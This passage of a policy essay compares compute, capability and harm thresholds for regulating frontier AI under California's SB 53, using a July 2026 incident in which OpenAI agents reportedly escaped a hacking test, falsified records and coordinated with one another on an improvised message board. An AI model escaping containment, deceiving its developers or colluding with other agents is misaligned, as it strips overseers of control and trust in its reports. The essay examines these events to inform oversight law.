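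SB 53 can also miss dangerous small models, because its coverage depends on training compute rather than risk. Suppose a company trains a small model on biological data with 10^24 operations, and the model can help an expert design a new virus. SB 53 does not cover the company, because the training run used a hundredth of the law's threshold, even if the virus would kill far more than 50 people. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this by setting two reporting thresholds, 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That approach requires someone to know in advance which subjects are dangerous.

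Like SB 53, a federal discussion draft would define "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" separately, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Trahan's office.

### How computing lines go out of date

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest of the four things to measure early, but it becomes a weaker indicator of danger every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, about two years and one month after a model is trained with 10^26 operations, a developer could train an equally capable one with only a tenth as many. SB 53 could therefore cover a model today but not its equally capable successor, which would be right at the European threshold.

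Spending growth causes the opposite problem. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, and many of them were no longer close to the best. A fixed line can therefore cover ordinary products while missing a small, specialized and dangerous one. The Commission can adjust its line, and California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. But regulators need other evidence about which models are dangerous to make those adjustments, so a computing line can't work for long by itself.

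### What the lines would have caught in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is useful for comparing the lines because investigators have described it in detail. OpenAI's models were among the most advanced in the world and had almost certainly taken more than 10^25 operations to train. A line based on training compute would have put them under supervision months earlier, but officials would not have learned from it that hacking was the problem.

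General ability would have been hardly more informative. In the simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues gave to eight models, the more capable ones did not always attack more often. A test of hacking ability would have been much more informative, but the agents broke out while OpenAI was running one. A company that waits for the result before adding safeguards may be too late, so it has to decide how securely to run the test based on what it already knows, such as the amount of computing used or the abilities of the previous model.

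Harm would have come last, and SB 53 might never have required a report. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents did falsify records, in a test meant to measure something else. But OpenAI would have had to decide that the risk had materially increased, and a company has reasons to decide otherwise.

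The agents also found one another on an improvised message board, which no list of dangerous abilities had led OpenAI to prepare for. This is the main weakness of lines tied to a named harm. Tests for such harms are the best available guide to weapons and hacking, but nobody can write one for a danger that nobody has thought of. General ability is a poor guide to any particular harm, but it has an advantage for unforeseen dangers because a more generally capable system can also do more things that are missing from the list.

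A threshold for general ability works best as a reason to examine a system more closely. Developers whose systems scored higher could have to run wider tests, give outside investigators more time with the model and isolate it more strictly. If the threshold were badly placed, the result would be some unnecessary testing, but no researcher would go to prison because of the mistake. Using the threshold to decide which crime someone has committed would require more precision than any present definition has.

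Skill at AI research is a named ability that may also be a sign of dangers nobody has listed, since it could lead to much more capable systems. Companies can measure it in their existing models. A law could require every large developer to publish the share of its research that AI completes with little supervision, as Anthropic has done. The percentage would not show when a superintelligence was about to appear, but officials could notice a rise as steep as Anthropic's between March and August 2026 before anyone had been hurt.
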